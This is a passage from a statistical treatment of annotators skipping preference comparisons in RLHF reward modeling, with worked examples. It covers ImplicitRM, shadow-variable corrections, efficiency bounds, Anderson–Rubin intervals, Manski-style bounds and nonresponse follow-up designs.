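The nearest work on selective feedback for reward models uses no shadow variable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying a response. People who dislike a response don't copy it, but many people who like one don't copy it either. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to predict p, the chance that a user likes a response, and another to predict t, the chance that a user acts on a preference. If nobody copied the response, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

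p (1 − t) / (1 − pt).

ImplicitRM uses this as a fractional label and updates both models in turn. For example, with p = 0.5 and t = 0.4, an uncopied response gets a label of 0.375 instead of 0.

The researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which positive ratings would lead to a copy. They then tested how well each method predicted the original ratings. The table gives the R² of four methods, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

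| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased positive-unlabelled loss | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative version | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The non-negative version did better than the unbiased one on all three datasets, which is some evidence that the fix helps reward models too. ImplicitRM did best. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained with its rewards scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 0.84 for the simplest method.

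Instead of using a shadow variable, ImplicitRM assumes that, given the text, whether users act is independent of whether they like the response. For comparisons, where annotators can record either preference, this would mean that labels are missing at random given the full text. ImplicitRM therefore does not correct for annotators who skip a comparison because their verdict would be awkward.

Even for copying, the assumption doesn't determine p and t separately. The records show only how often people copy a response, which is the product pt. A 20% copying rate could mean that half of people like the response and 40% of those copy it, or that a quarter like it and 80% of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the copying rate alone can't establish that the estimates are correct. Separating p from t requires some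 restriction on how liking and acting vary with the text.

Adding a shadow variable would not be enough either. The developer can use copies to learn how Z is distributed among people who like a response, but has no records from people who dislike one, because their response probability is zero. The developer would need at least some explicit negative feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-down button.

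## How much information is lost by using only answered pairs

Fitting a reward model to only the answered comparisons leaves fewer labels to learn from. If annotators mostly skip hard pairs, the missing labels are also the ones that show how people weigh one quality against another. If skips depend on the label the annotator would have given, a shadow variable can remove the bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise, sometimes so imprecise that ignoring the skips would have been safer.

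### Labels missing at random

Suppose labels are missing at random given the full text, and the reward model is correct, meaning that some choice of weights gives the true reward gap for every pair. Then a skipped pair adds nothing to the log-likelihood, and maximum likelihood on the answered pairs is efficient, so in large samples no method can get more precise weights by adding the skipped pairs.

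This changes if the reward model is too simple. Suppose its only weight is for length, and there are 500 comparisons about chat and 500 about code. In chat, 73% of annotators prefer the longer response, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. In code, they split evenly. Annotators answer 90% of the chat comparisons and 30% of the code comparisons, whichever response they prefer.

| Labels used | Share preferring the longer response | Fitted gap |
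|---|---|---|
| Answered comparisons only | 67% | 0.72 |
| All comparisons, if nobody had skipped | 62% | 0.47 |

Each gap is a compromise between chat and code, so it is right for neither. The two gaps differ because the skips changed the mix of chat and code. The developer can recover 0.47 by weighting each chat answer by 1/0.9 and each code answer by 1/0.3, the inverses of their response rates. Estimating those rates requires the text of the skipped pairs, even though those pairs have no labels.

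Unequal weights reduce precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be as precise:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it is 450, although the developer has 600 answers. Giving the model a separate length weight for code would make it correct, and the skipped pairs would again add nothing, but the developer would have only 150 answers to estimate that weight from.

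### What hard pairs reveal

Some answers are worth more than others, even when labels are missing at random. Let w be the reward model's weights and d the difference between the two responses' features, so that Δ = w·d. One comparison contributes

Y (w·d) − log(1 + exp(w·d))

to the log-likelihood. Its derivative with respect to w is (Y − p)d, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. At the true weights this derivative averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information,

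p(1 − p) dd′.

Here dd′ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth feature differences. Information adds up over comparisons, and the inverse of the total gives the smallest variance the estimated weights can have in large samples.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. Liu and colleagues point out that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little information. If the feature differences are equally large, one answer about an evenly matched pair carries as much information as five or six answers about pairs with a gap of 3.

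The matrix dd′ determines which weights the answer gives information about. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and warmth, each with a true weight of 1.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| First response | More accurate and warmer | More accurate but colder |
| Feature difference d | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Reward gap | 2 | 0 |
| Prefer the first response | 88% | 50% |
| What the answers help estimate | Sum of the weights | Difference between the weights |
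| Information about it per answer | 0.105 | 0.25 |

If annotators skip every hard pair, the developer learns only that the weights add up to 2. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit equally well, and more easy pairs would not distinguish between them. Yet a model with weights (0, 2) would score a warm wrong answer higher than a cold correct one. Many developers add a penalty for large weights, which would select (1, 1). Those are the true weights here, but the penalty would select them even if the true weights were 1.8 and 0.2.

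Usually annotators skip only some of the hard pairs. The next table gives standard errors for 1,000 comparisons, half of them easy.

| Answers | Easy | Hard | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skips | 500 | 500 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Skips unrelated to difficulty | 275 | 275 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Skips on hard pairs only | 500 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The last two rows both have 550 answers, but the difference between the weights is more than twice as uncertain when the skips fall on hard pairs. A developer who reports only the number of labels would miss this loss of precision.

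Skips can also make plans for efficient data collection less effective. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose comparisons to maximise the Fisher information, which favours pairs with uncertain outcomes. Annotators may be especially likely to skip those pairs. If they answer 20% of the hard pairs above and 90% of the easy ones, each hard pair the developer sends out yields 0.05 units of information on average, and each easy pair yields 0.094. The developer still needs the hard pairs, because the easy ones give no information about the difference. It would be better to pay annotators for the extra time hard pairs take.

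### When a skip is itself informative

If annotators skip because they barely prefer either response, a skip is evidence that the reward gap is small, and a tie model can use it. The table shows how much information about the gap one comparison provides under the Rao–Kupper threshold rule, assuming the developer knows the threshold is τ = 1.

| True gap | Forced choice | Which side people choose, if they answer | Whether they answer |
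|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.066 | 0.133 |

At gaps of 1 and 2, answers and skips together are more informative than a forced choice, because a skip is evidence about the strength of preference. At a gap of 0, whether people answer adds no information, because the skip rate peaks there and a slight change in the gap barely affects it.

The tie model could therefore recover some of the information lost from the hard pairs. For example, if annotators skip 38% of them, the two weights must differ by 1. The skip rate can't be used to tell which weight is larger, since (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) predict the same rate, but a modest number of answers could settle this. If the skip rate is near its maximum of 46%, the weights must be close to equal, though measuring a small difference takes many comparisons. A difference of 0.5 lowers the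 skip rate by only 2 percentage points, which is about the standard error with 500 hard pairs.

The easy pairs are enough to estimate the threshold τ, because their answers and skips together determine both τ and the sum of the weights. But this works only if the threshold is the same for easy and hard pairs. If people skip the hard pairs because they are long and take effort to read, the tie model will wrongly attribute those skips to indifference.

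### The best precision a correction can achieve

When skips depend on the label, the developer has to estimate the response probabilities as well as the preferences. The semiparametric efficiency bound shows how precise the preference estimates can still be. It is the smallest large-sample variance possible for an estimator that works under every distribution the assumptions allow, including those that no short formula describes. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the underlying theory through one-parameter models contained in the larger one. Each has its own Fisher information, which determines its minimum variance. An estimator that is valid for all of them can't have a lower variance than the minimum in the least favourable model, where that minimum is largest.

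Dong and colleagues derive the bound for a developer who has two AI-generated labels for every item and a fixed budget for human work. Some items get a correct label, and others get a cheaper human judgement of which AI label is closer to the truth. The developer uses only recorded information to decide which items get which, so the labels are missing at random by design. Annotators' skips aren't planned this way, so a bound derived under that assumption can be too optimistic.

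For a shadow variable, Li and colleagues show how to calculate the variance from the influence of each comparison, which is how strongly it pulls the estimate up or down. In the joke example, θ is the share who prefer the cruel joke (0.5), the skip odds are a = 1.5 for people who prefer the cruel joke and b = 0.25 for the rest, and δ is the number that fills in a missing label, 1.4 for fans of dark humour and −0.6 for everyone else. The influence is

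- δ − θ for a skipped comparison
- Y + (skip odds for Y) × (Y − δ) − θ for an answered one.

The variance of the estimate is the average squared influence divided by n.

| Comparison | Share of all comparisons | Influence | Share × influence² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-humour fan, prefers the cruel joke | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.002 |
| Dark-humour fan, prefers the mild joke | 0.12 | −0.85 | 0.087 |
| Not a fan, prefers the cruel joke | 0.04 | 2.90 | 0.336 |
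| Not a fan, prefers the mild joke | 0.28 | −0.35 | 0.034 |
| Dark-humour fan, skipped | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.219 |
| Not a fan, skipped | 0.13 | −1.10 | 0.157 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.835 |

The variance is therefore 0.835/n. If everyone had answered, it would be θ(1 − θ)/n, or 0.25/n. With a thousand comparisons, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with the skips and 1.6 without them. Since 0.25/0.835 is 0.30, the 600 recorded labels give about as precise an estimate as 300 labels from a random sample of annotators. If the 400 skips had been unrelated to which joke the annotator preferred, the 600 labels would have been as informative as 600 from a random sample.

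Forty annotators who don't enjoy dark humour but prefer the cruel joke account for 40% of the estimate's variance, because the estimate depends heavily on how many such people happen to answer.

No other method could do better without further assumptions, because the five equations for a binary label and a binary shadow variable Z have only one solution. If Z had more values, methods could differ in how well they combined the extra equations.

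### How the loss depends on relevance

Shan, Li and Ai (2024), in *Efficient Nonparametric Inference of Causal Mediation Effects with Nonignorable Missing Confounders*, measure the cost of missing data by comparing the efficiency bound with the one for complete data. They study missing background variables, not missing labels, but the same comparison works here. Let f₁ be the share with Z = 1 among people who prefer the first response and f₀ the share among the rest. Simplifying the average squared influence gives

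n × variance = θ(1 − θ) + [ θ a f₁(1 − f₁) + (1 − θ) b f₀(1 − f₀) ] / (f₁ − f₀)².

The first term is the variance with complete labels, and the second is the cost of the skips. In the joke example, the second term is

(0.5 × 1.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.21) / 0.5² = 0.585,

which brings the total to 0.835. The cost disappears if nobody skips, or if Z reveals the label exactly. It grows quickly as f₁ and f₀ get closer, because their difference is squared in the denominator. Suppose the questionnaire had asked a vaguer question, to which 60% of people who prefer the cruel joke and 50% of the rest said yes. The second term would then be

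(0.5 × 1.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 0.1² = 21.1.

The next table keeps the same preferences and skip odds and varies only the questionnaire.

| f₁ and f₀ | n × variance | What the 600 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 1,000 labels |
| 80% and 30% | 0.835 | 300 labels |
| 65% and 35% | 2.46 | 102 labels |
| 60% and 50% | 21.4 | 12 labels |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 87.5 | 3 labels |

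The third row has a correlation of 0.30 between Z and the label, similar to the weaker AI measurements in the customer-service study. The last row corresponds to presentation order in HelpSteer2, if position caused the whole difference there. Even if order satisfied exclusion, a developer would need about a hundred times as many comparisons to get the same precision as with the original questionnaire.

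With the 60% and 50% questionnaire and a thousand comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 14.6 points. Complete-case analysis has a standard error of 1.9 points but is 17 points too low. By these large-sample formulas, the correction has a smaller average squared error than complete-case analysis only above about 760 comparisons. At 100,000 comparisons, its standard error would be 1.5 points, so a large developer could use a fairly weak shadow variable to estimate a single share. But training a reward model requires estimating many weights, which leaves far fewer comparisons for each.

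Collecting Z from more people helps only a little. Suppose the developer obtained questionnaire answers from a million people in the same population who never saw the jokes. The developer would then know the share who enjoy dark humour almost exactly, but the variance would fall only from 0.835/n to 0.772/n. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels, including how closely they match the questionnaire answers.

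Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. Their method uses older chatbots to learn how each AI judge's verdicts relate to human ones, then estimates how people would score a new chatbot that only AI judges have evaluated. The method reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, but as the number of AI comparisons grows, the variance of any score affected by uncertainty in the human scale approaches a floor that depends only on the number and design of the human comparisons.

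### What the effective sample size leaves out

A developer who corrects for skips by weighting the answers might use the effective sample size to judge the result. Bücker derives an exact large-sample formula for it. If s is the share of comparisons skipped, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + s + s²Λ),

where Λ measures how unequal the weights are. In the joke example, Λ is the average of R × (skip odds)² over all comparisons, divided by the square of the average of R × (skip odds):

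Λ = (0.2 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25²) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25)² = 2.97.

With s = 0.4, the effective sample size is 1,000/1.875, or 533. It cannot exceed the number of answers and equals that number only if all the weights are equal.

Yet in the table above, the same answers are worth 300 labels, or 12 with the vaguer questionnaire. The figure of 533 would be right if the developer knew the weights in advance, but it leaves out the uncertainty from estimating them, which depends on the shadow variable's relevance. Bücker proves that Λ does not depend on relevance, so a large effective sample size does not show that the shadow variable is strong enough.

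For a binary label, Bücker shows that Λ stays below a finite limit no matter how strongly skipping depends on the label. The joke example shows why. The weights are most unequal if all 400 people who skipped prefer the cruel joke. Each of the 200 recorded votes for that joke then counts for three people, each vote for the mild joke counts for one, and the effective sample size is 455. If everyone who skipped prefers the mild joke, the effective sample size is 556.

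The limit can still be low if few people on one side answer. The German bank in Bücker's study accepted 4,000 applications, but the effective sample size was only 342 with weights that assumed missingness at random. It was 154 with weights from the published model, in which acceptance also depended on repayment. Developers should therefore calculate the effective sample size from the response model they use.

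Continuous outcomes, such as scores from a slider, may have no such limit. In Bücker's simulated data with a normally distributed outcome, a moderately strong dependence reduced 2 million cases to an effective sample size of 96,000. Estimates of that effective sample size from three simulated samples of 2 million cases were 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000. A few very large weights dominate the calculation, so the estimate is least reliable as a warning when the most information is lost.

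### Intervals when the shadow variable is weak

A developer would normally report a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works if the estimate is roughly normally distributed. The estimate is not roughly normal when the shadow variable is weak, because its formula divides by f₁ − f₀, which may be close to zero in the sample.

An Anderson–Rubin interval avoids the division. For each candidate share θ, it tests whether

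P(Z = 1) = θ f₁ + (1 − θ) f₀

is compatible with the data, and it keeps every θ that the test does not reject. If Z is nearly irrelevant, the two sides may agree for any θ, and the interval includes everything.

| Questionnaire | Wald interval, 95% | Anderson–Rubin interval, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 44% to 56% | 45% to 56% |
| 60% and 50% | 21% to 79% | 23% to 100% |

With the stronger questionnaire, the intervals nearly agree. With the weaker one, the Wald interval excludes shares above 79%, although the questionnaire provides no evidence against them. If those thousand annotators are the group of interest, the recorded votes alone limit the true share to between 20% and 60%, and the weaker questionnaire rules out almost nothing more. A relevance check would have given a warning. The squared difference between f₁ and f₀, divided by its sampling variance, is about 189 for the stronger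 questionnaire and 5.5 for the weaker one, which is below Bücker's recommended minimum of 10.

Bücker used simulations with a continuous outcome to compare the two kinds of interval for the coefficient that describes how strongly the chance of a response depends on the outcome. Relevance is the correlation between Z and the part of the outcome that X does not explain.

| Relevance | Cases | Wald coverage | Anderson–Rubin coverage | Anderson–Rubin intervals with two finite ends |
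|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 97.6% | 94.8% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 93.0% | 96.3% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 92.1% | 96.0% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 90.5% | 95.3% | 7% |

Each row comes from 400 simulations, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The Anderson–Rubin intervals contained the true coefficient about 95% of the time in every row. For the Wald intervals, this fell to around 90% at the lowest relevance, a fairly small shortfall. A larger problem is that Wald intervals always have two finite ends, even though the data could rarely limit the coefficient on both sides at a relevance of 0.05 (last column).

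More data helps only if relevance does not shrink at the same time. When Bücker reduced relevance in proportion to 1/√n, Wald coverage was 92.1% with 500 cases, 89.0% with 2,000 and 90.9% with 8,000, so it did not return to 95% over this range. According to Bücker, data on binary outcomes cannot limit the coefficient when relevance is below about 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for a thousand comparisons.

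### When the correction is worse than ignoring the skips

Bücker also measured the errors of Li and colleagues' method, which replaces the missing part of the loss with a function of Z. The plain version inverts a matrix that is nearly singular when Z is weak. A regularised version adds a small number, the ridge penalty, to the matrix's diagonal to keep the result stable. The table gives the median error in the target parameter for selected cells of the simulation. With complete data, the median error was about 0.03 at 500 cases and lower in larger samples.

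| Relevance | Cases | Complete-case analysis | Correction without regularisation | Correction with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.497 | 0.733 | 0.464 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.498 | 0.635 | 0.440 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.500 | 0.317 | 0.271 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.665 | 0.406 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 0.499 | 0.312 | 0.261 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 0.504 | 0.295 | 0.257 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.501 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

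Complete-case analysis has a bias of 0.5, so its error is about the same at every sample size. The unregularised correction did worse than complete-case analysis in three of the simulation's 15 cells: at a relevance of 0.05 with 500 or 2,000 cases, and at 0.10 with 500. It also did worse at the same three combinations in a second design with different coefficients and a skewed covariate. In that design, its error in the weakest case was 1.83, compared with 0.87 for complete-case analysis.

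The regularised correction beat complete-case analysis in every cell of both designs, but in the weakest cell it reduced the error only from 0.497 to 0.464. The penalty mostly prevented extreme estimates there and could not supply the information that Z lacked.

Inverse weighting had smaller errors than the regularised correction in the weakest cell (median 0.423), but it failed to converge in about a quarter of attempts. At a relevance of 0.2 or more, the three corrections performed about equally well. All of these simulations used a shadow variable that satisfied exclusion exactly, which an RLHF developer can't count on.

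## What can be learned without a valid shadow variable

A developer who can't defend the exclusion condition can still report a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. They can also collect some extra answers in a way that reveals what the people who skipped would have said.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the skips

In the example of the two jokes, 200 of a thousand annotators preferred the cruel joke, 400 preferred the mild one and 400 skipped. These counts alone limit the true share for the cruel joke to between 20% and 60%. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of annotators skipped, and a larger sample would not narrow it. The corresponding reward gap is between −1.39 and 0.41, so the developer can't tell which joke deserves the higher reward.

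For ratings from 1 to M, the range of possible averages has a width of (M − 1) times the skip rate. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong explain this in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, following earlier work by Charles Manski.

Sometimes the range is enough to show which response is more popular. A response is certain to be the more popular one if it wins more than half of all comparisons, including skipped ones in the total. In the Vienna university survey, London would have 61% support against Paris even if every student with no preference had chosen Paris. But more students had no preference between Barcelona and Milan, so Barcelona's share could be anywhere from 44% to 66%.

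These ranges are only useful for groups of comparisons. If a pair's only annotator skips it, the range for that pair is 0% to 100%, so the developer has to pool similar pairs, such as all comparisons of a cruel joke with a mild one.

### Keeping exclusion but dropping completeness

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong narrow the range with what they call a weak shadow variable, which must satisfy exclusion but need not vary enough to distinguish all the label's values. The result is usually a range rather than a single number.

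Recall the thousand annotators who compared a short answer, A, with a long one, B, and could also say "about the same". Z recorded whether they like brief answers. The skip odds for the three labels had to satisfy

160 a(A) + 50 a(same) + 60 a(B) = 200

40 a(A) + 50 a(same) + 240 a(B) = 200.

These two equations have many solutions, but skip odds can't be negative, which rules some out. Among the remaining solutions, the method finds the lowest and highest possible values of the target quantity. The equations and the target are both linear in the skip odds, so finding each value is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

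| | Range with no assumptions | Range with Z as a weak shadow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 20% to 60% | 20% to 40% |
| About the same | 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% |
| Prefers B | 30% to 70% | 30% to 50% |

The questionnaire halves the range for A and for B but adds no information about how many people are undecided. It does show that B is more popular than A, because B leads by exactly 10 points in every solution, whereas without Z the lead could be anything from −30 to 50 points. Adding another weak shadow variable may narrow the ranges further and cannot widen them, because the skip odds then have to satisfy more equations.

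Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on simulated ratings from 1 to 6. People with extreme ratings responded 90% of the time, and people who would have given a 4 responded 20% of the time. The shadow variable had only two values. With unlimited data, the range for the average rating was 3.893 to 4.132, which contained the true average of 3.900.

The range is this narrow partly because the simulation suits the method. The chance that Z = 1 rises by 15 percentage points with each step from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5, then by 5 points from 5 to 6. If the last step had also been 15 points, the steps would all have been equal and the average could have been recovered exactly. The range's width comes entirely from not knowing how many nonrespondents would have given a 6. Few would have, so the true average is much closer to the lower end than to the midpoint, 4.01.

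The researchers also applied the method to the JD.com customer-service conversations, again using language models to simulate which customers would leave a rating. They drew 100 sets of responses for each of the 108 combinations of prompt and models.

On the five-point scale, the ranges were 0.23 wide on average, compared with 2.05 without a shadow variable. A width of 2.05 implies that about half of the ratings were missing. The midpoint of the range was off by 0.06 on average. Depending on the models, this error was 26% to 49% smaller than that of the best alternative. The alternatives included complete-case analysis and Heckman's selection model, which assumes normally distributed errors. Yes-or-no prompts gave the narrowest ranges, at 0.16, so a useful measurement doesn't need many values.

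These widths assume that exclusion holds exactly, but the researchers' own tests found small violations, so a narrow range can miss the true value. The ratings were also easier to estimate than most preferences because 91% of them were 3 or 4.

Real counts contain random error, so sometimes no set of skip odds reproduces all of them. The method therefore allows mismatches but penalises them. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, can fail for these ranges. In the simulation, an upper confidence limit that should have held 90% of the time held only 82%. Repeating the analysis on much smaller subsamples brought the rate close to 90%.

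Bücker distinguishes a failure of completeness from low relevance. If a shadow variable satisfies completeness but has low relevance, the confidence interval still shrinks as data accumulate, however slowly. If completeness fails, the range of possible values generally has a minimum width that more data can't reduce.

### Allowing exclusion to fail by a limited amount

For most of the records in an RLHF project, exclusion is the more doubtful condition. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong replace it with a limit, ρ, on how far it can fail. Among people with the same label, the log-odds of responding at any value of Z may differ by at most ρ from the log-odds for the whole group. Setting ρ to 0 gives exclusion. Suppose 40% of the people who prefer the cruel joke respond. With ρ = 0.2, the response rate among the fans of dark humour in that group can be anywhere from 35% to 45%, and so can the rate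 among the rest of the group. With ρ = 0.5, the range is 29% to 52%.

In the noisy-test calculation, exclusion means that among people who prefer the same joke, the share of fans is the same for those who answered and those who skipped. A limit of ρ lets the share of fans, and the share of non-fans, differ between these two groups by a factor of up to exp(ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.2.

- Of the people who answered and prefer the cruel joke, 20% are not fans. Among those who skipped, the figure can be from 16.4% to 24.4%, so between 75.6% and 83.6% are fans.
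- Of the people who answered and prefer the mild joke, 30% are fans. Among those who skipped, the figure can be from 24.6% to 36.6%.

The records show that 270 of the 400 people who skipped are fans. Let N be the number of them who prefer the cruel joke. N is largest when both percentages are as low as possible:

0.756 N + 0.246 (400 − N) = 270, so N = 337.

It is smallest when both are as high as possible:

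0.836 N + 0.366 (400 − N) = 270, so N = 263.

Adding the 200 recorded votes gives a true share between 46% and 54%.

For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.65, and the same steps give a lower end of 39%. Fans could make up as little as 67.0% of the people who skipped and prefer the cruel joke. This is below the observed 67.5% share of fans among all 400 who skipped, so all 400 could prefer the cruel joke, and the upper end is 60%, the same as with no assumptions.

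| Limit ρ | Lowest share preferring the cruel joke | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 60% |
| 0.82 or more | 20% | 60% |

The developer can't determine the right limit from the records, so it has to come from other evidence. In the customer-service experiment, response rates among conversations with the same rating varied by up to 4.5 percentage points on average. Around a response rate of 40%, that is about 0.19 in log-odds, which suggests a limit of 0.1 or 0.2. But those customers were simulated, and real annotators may behave differently.

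It may be easier to ask how large a violation would overturn a conclusion. The cruel joke received 33% of the recorded votes, and the claim that this figure is too low holds for any limit up to about 0.63. The earlier alternative, in which fans of dark humour are bored and skips have nothing to do with the preferred joke, requires a limit of 0.74. A developer who considers that much boredom implausible can still conclude that 33% is too low. For any limit above zero, it remains uncertain which joke is more popular.

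### Forcing a choice in a random subset

The developer can remove the skip button for a random sample of comparisons. If annotators then report their real preferences, the forced labels are representative of all comparisons, so the developer needs no assumption about skips. With a hundred forced choices, the estimated share who prefer the cruel joke would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. With three hundred, the standard error would be 2.9 points, the same as from a thousand comparisons with skips allowed if the questionnaire is a valid shadow variable.

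Political scientists have studied the effect of forced choices in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two options, such as candidates or policies, that differ in several features. In *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, Miller and Ziegler (2024) show theoretically that letting people abstain can change the sign of a feature's estimated effect. Their earlier study plan (2022) describes a way to measure this by requiring some respondents to choose between two news stories and letting others, picked at random, abstain.

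*Measuring Absolute and Relative Levels of Policy Support using Conjoint Choice Experiments* (Smith and Kolcava, 2024) found a smaller problem in a study of carbon taxes in the United States. Relative support for different policies was similar across response formats, but the absolute level depended heavily on the format and on whether people could abstain. This is mildly encouraging because a reward model uses only relative preferences. However, people's reasons for abstaining from a question on taxes may have little in common with an annotator's reasons for skipping.

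If forced and voluntary labels differ, the developer still has to find out why. Selective skipping would produce a difference, but so would forced answers that don't reflect what people think. The risk depends on why people skip:

- Annotators who find a pair too long to read may guess, which pulls the estimated reward gap towards zero.
- Annotators who want to avoid an awkward verdict may give the respectable answer. If half of the 300 people who skipped and prefer the cruel joke claimed to prefer the mild one, the forced share would be 35%, barely above the 33% from complete-case analysis.
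- Annotators with a weak preference will probably report their slight leaning. In this case the forced answer is closest to the missing label, if the skipped comparison has one at all.

A format from market research records both a choice and the wish to avoid it. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues had people pick their favourite product and then say whether they would buy it. People considered their budget only in the second answer, so they judged preference and affordability separately. An RLHF developer could ask annotators for a choice and then ask whether they would rather have skipped. This would give the developer Y and an approximate R for the same comparison, both of which are needed to test whether a proposed shadow variable satisfies exclusion. R would be only approximate because annotators lose no pay by saying they would have skipped, but might lose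 some by skipping.

### Re-asking a sample of skipped comparisons

Forced choices on random comparisons are inefficient because most of them go to people who would have answered anyway. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing questionnaires first, then sending interviewers only to a random sample of those who didn't reply.

For the jokes, the developer might go back to 100 of the 400 people who skipped. If 75 of them prefer the cruel joke, about 300 of the 400 do, and the estimated share is (200 + 300) / 1,000, or 50%. The variance of the estimate is

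[ θ(1 − θ) + s (k − 1) v ] / n,

where θ is the true share, s is the skip rate, k is the number of skipped comparisons for each one the developer follows up, and v is the variance of the label among people who skipped. Here that is [0.25 + 0.4 × 3 × 0.1875] / 1,000, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Source of information about the skips | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 forced choices on random comparisons | 5.0 points |
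| 300 forced choices on random comparisons | 2.9 points |
| The questionnaire, if exclusion holds | 2.9 points |
| 45 re-asked skips | 2.9 points |
| 100 re-asked skips | 2.2 points |

Forty-five follow-up answers are therefore as informative as a good shadow variable for all thousand annotators, and they don't require the exclusion assumption. They are also simple to use in a reward model, since if the developer follows up a quarter of the skips, each new answer counts four times in the training loss. All the weights are positive, and the developer knows them in advance.

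The follow-up also tests exclusion. About 75 of the 100 people should prefer the cruel joke if the questionnaire is a valid shadow variable, compared with about 43 if skips depend only on the questionnaire answer. A developer who finds about 75 has some reason to trust the questionnaire for later batches of similar comparisons.

The annotators who skipped a pair have to be the ones who label it later. If the developer instead passes the pair to new annotators until one of them labels it, people who prefer the mild joke will again answer twice as often as people who prefer the cruel one, and the cruel joke will again be preferred in only 33% of the new labels.

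Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample responds. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) says this is no longer realistic. But even an incomplete follow-up narrows the assumption-free range. Suppose 80 of the 100 people answer and 60 of those 80 prefer the cruel joke. Then between 60 and 80 of the 100 prefer it, so the overall share is between 44% and 52%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is 8 percentage points wide, compared with 40 without the follow-up.

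High response rates are possible with some effort. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey with response rates of 27% in one state and 39% in another. The researchers followed up with 1,300 people who hadn't replied, offering them money and a shorter questionnaire, and more than 90% answered. For a yes-or-no question in the state with the lower rate, this would narrow the assumption-free range from 73 percentage points to about 7.

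Follow-up costs more per answer than the original survey, so statistical agencies sometimes follow up with only a sample of nonrespondents. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey twice restricted its telephone follow-up to a random subsample. On a fixed budget, contacting more people means making fewer attempts to reach each one. Neusy and colleagues simulated this tradeoff with data from real business surveys. The best plan was roughly to choose the smallest sample that would use up the budget if there were no limit on the number of calls. Larger samples left more cases unresolved. An RLHF developer should likewise choose a small sample of skips and follow up on them persistently.

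Annotators who are asked again may still not give the answer that was missing. Offering money or a shorter task helps with pairs they skipped because they were long. It helps less with pairs they skipped because the verdict was awkward to give, where a promise of anonymity might work better. Some annotators will also click anything to finish. If 40% of those asked again chose at random, only 65 of the 100 would choose the cruel joke, and the estimated share would fall from 50% to 46%.

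### Randomised incentives and skip rules

A developer who can't go back to the same annotators can instead use an instrument, such as the randomised bonus described earlier. The developer could also put the skip button inside a menu for a random half of the annotators. Either works only if it doesn't change what people answer.

Suppose a generous bonus raises the response rate from 40% to 80% among people who prefer the cruel joke and from 80% to 96% among the rest.

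| | Cruel joke | Mild joke | Skipped | Range with no assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| With the bonus | 40% | 48% | 12% | 40% to 52% |

As in the earlier bonus example, the true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 40% and 52%. A rule against skipping is the extreme case of such an instrument, because it reduces the range to a single point.

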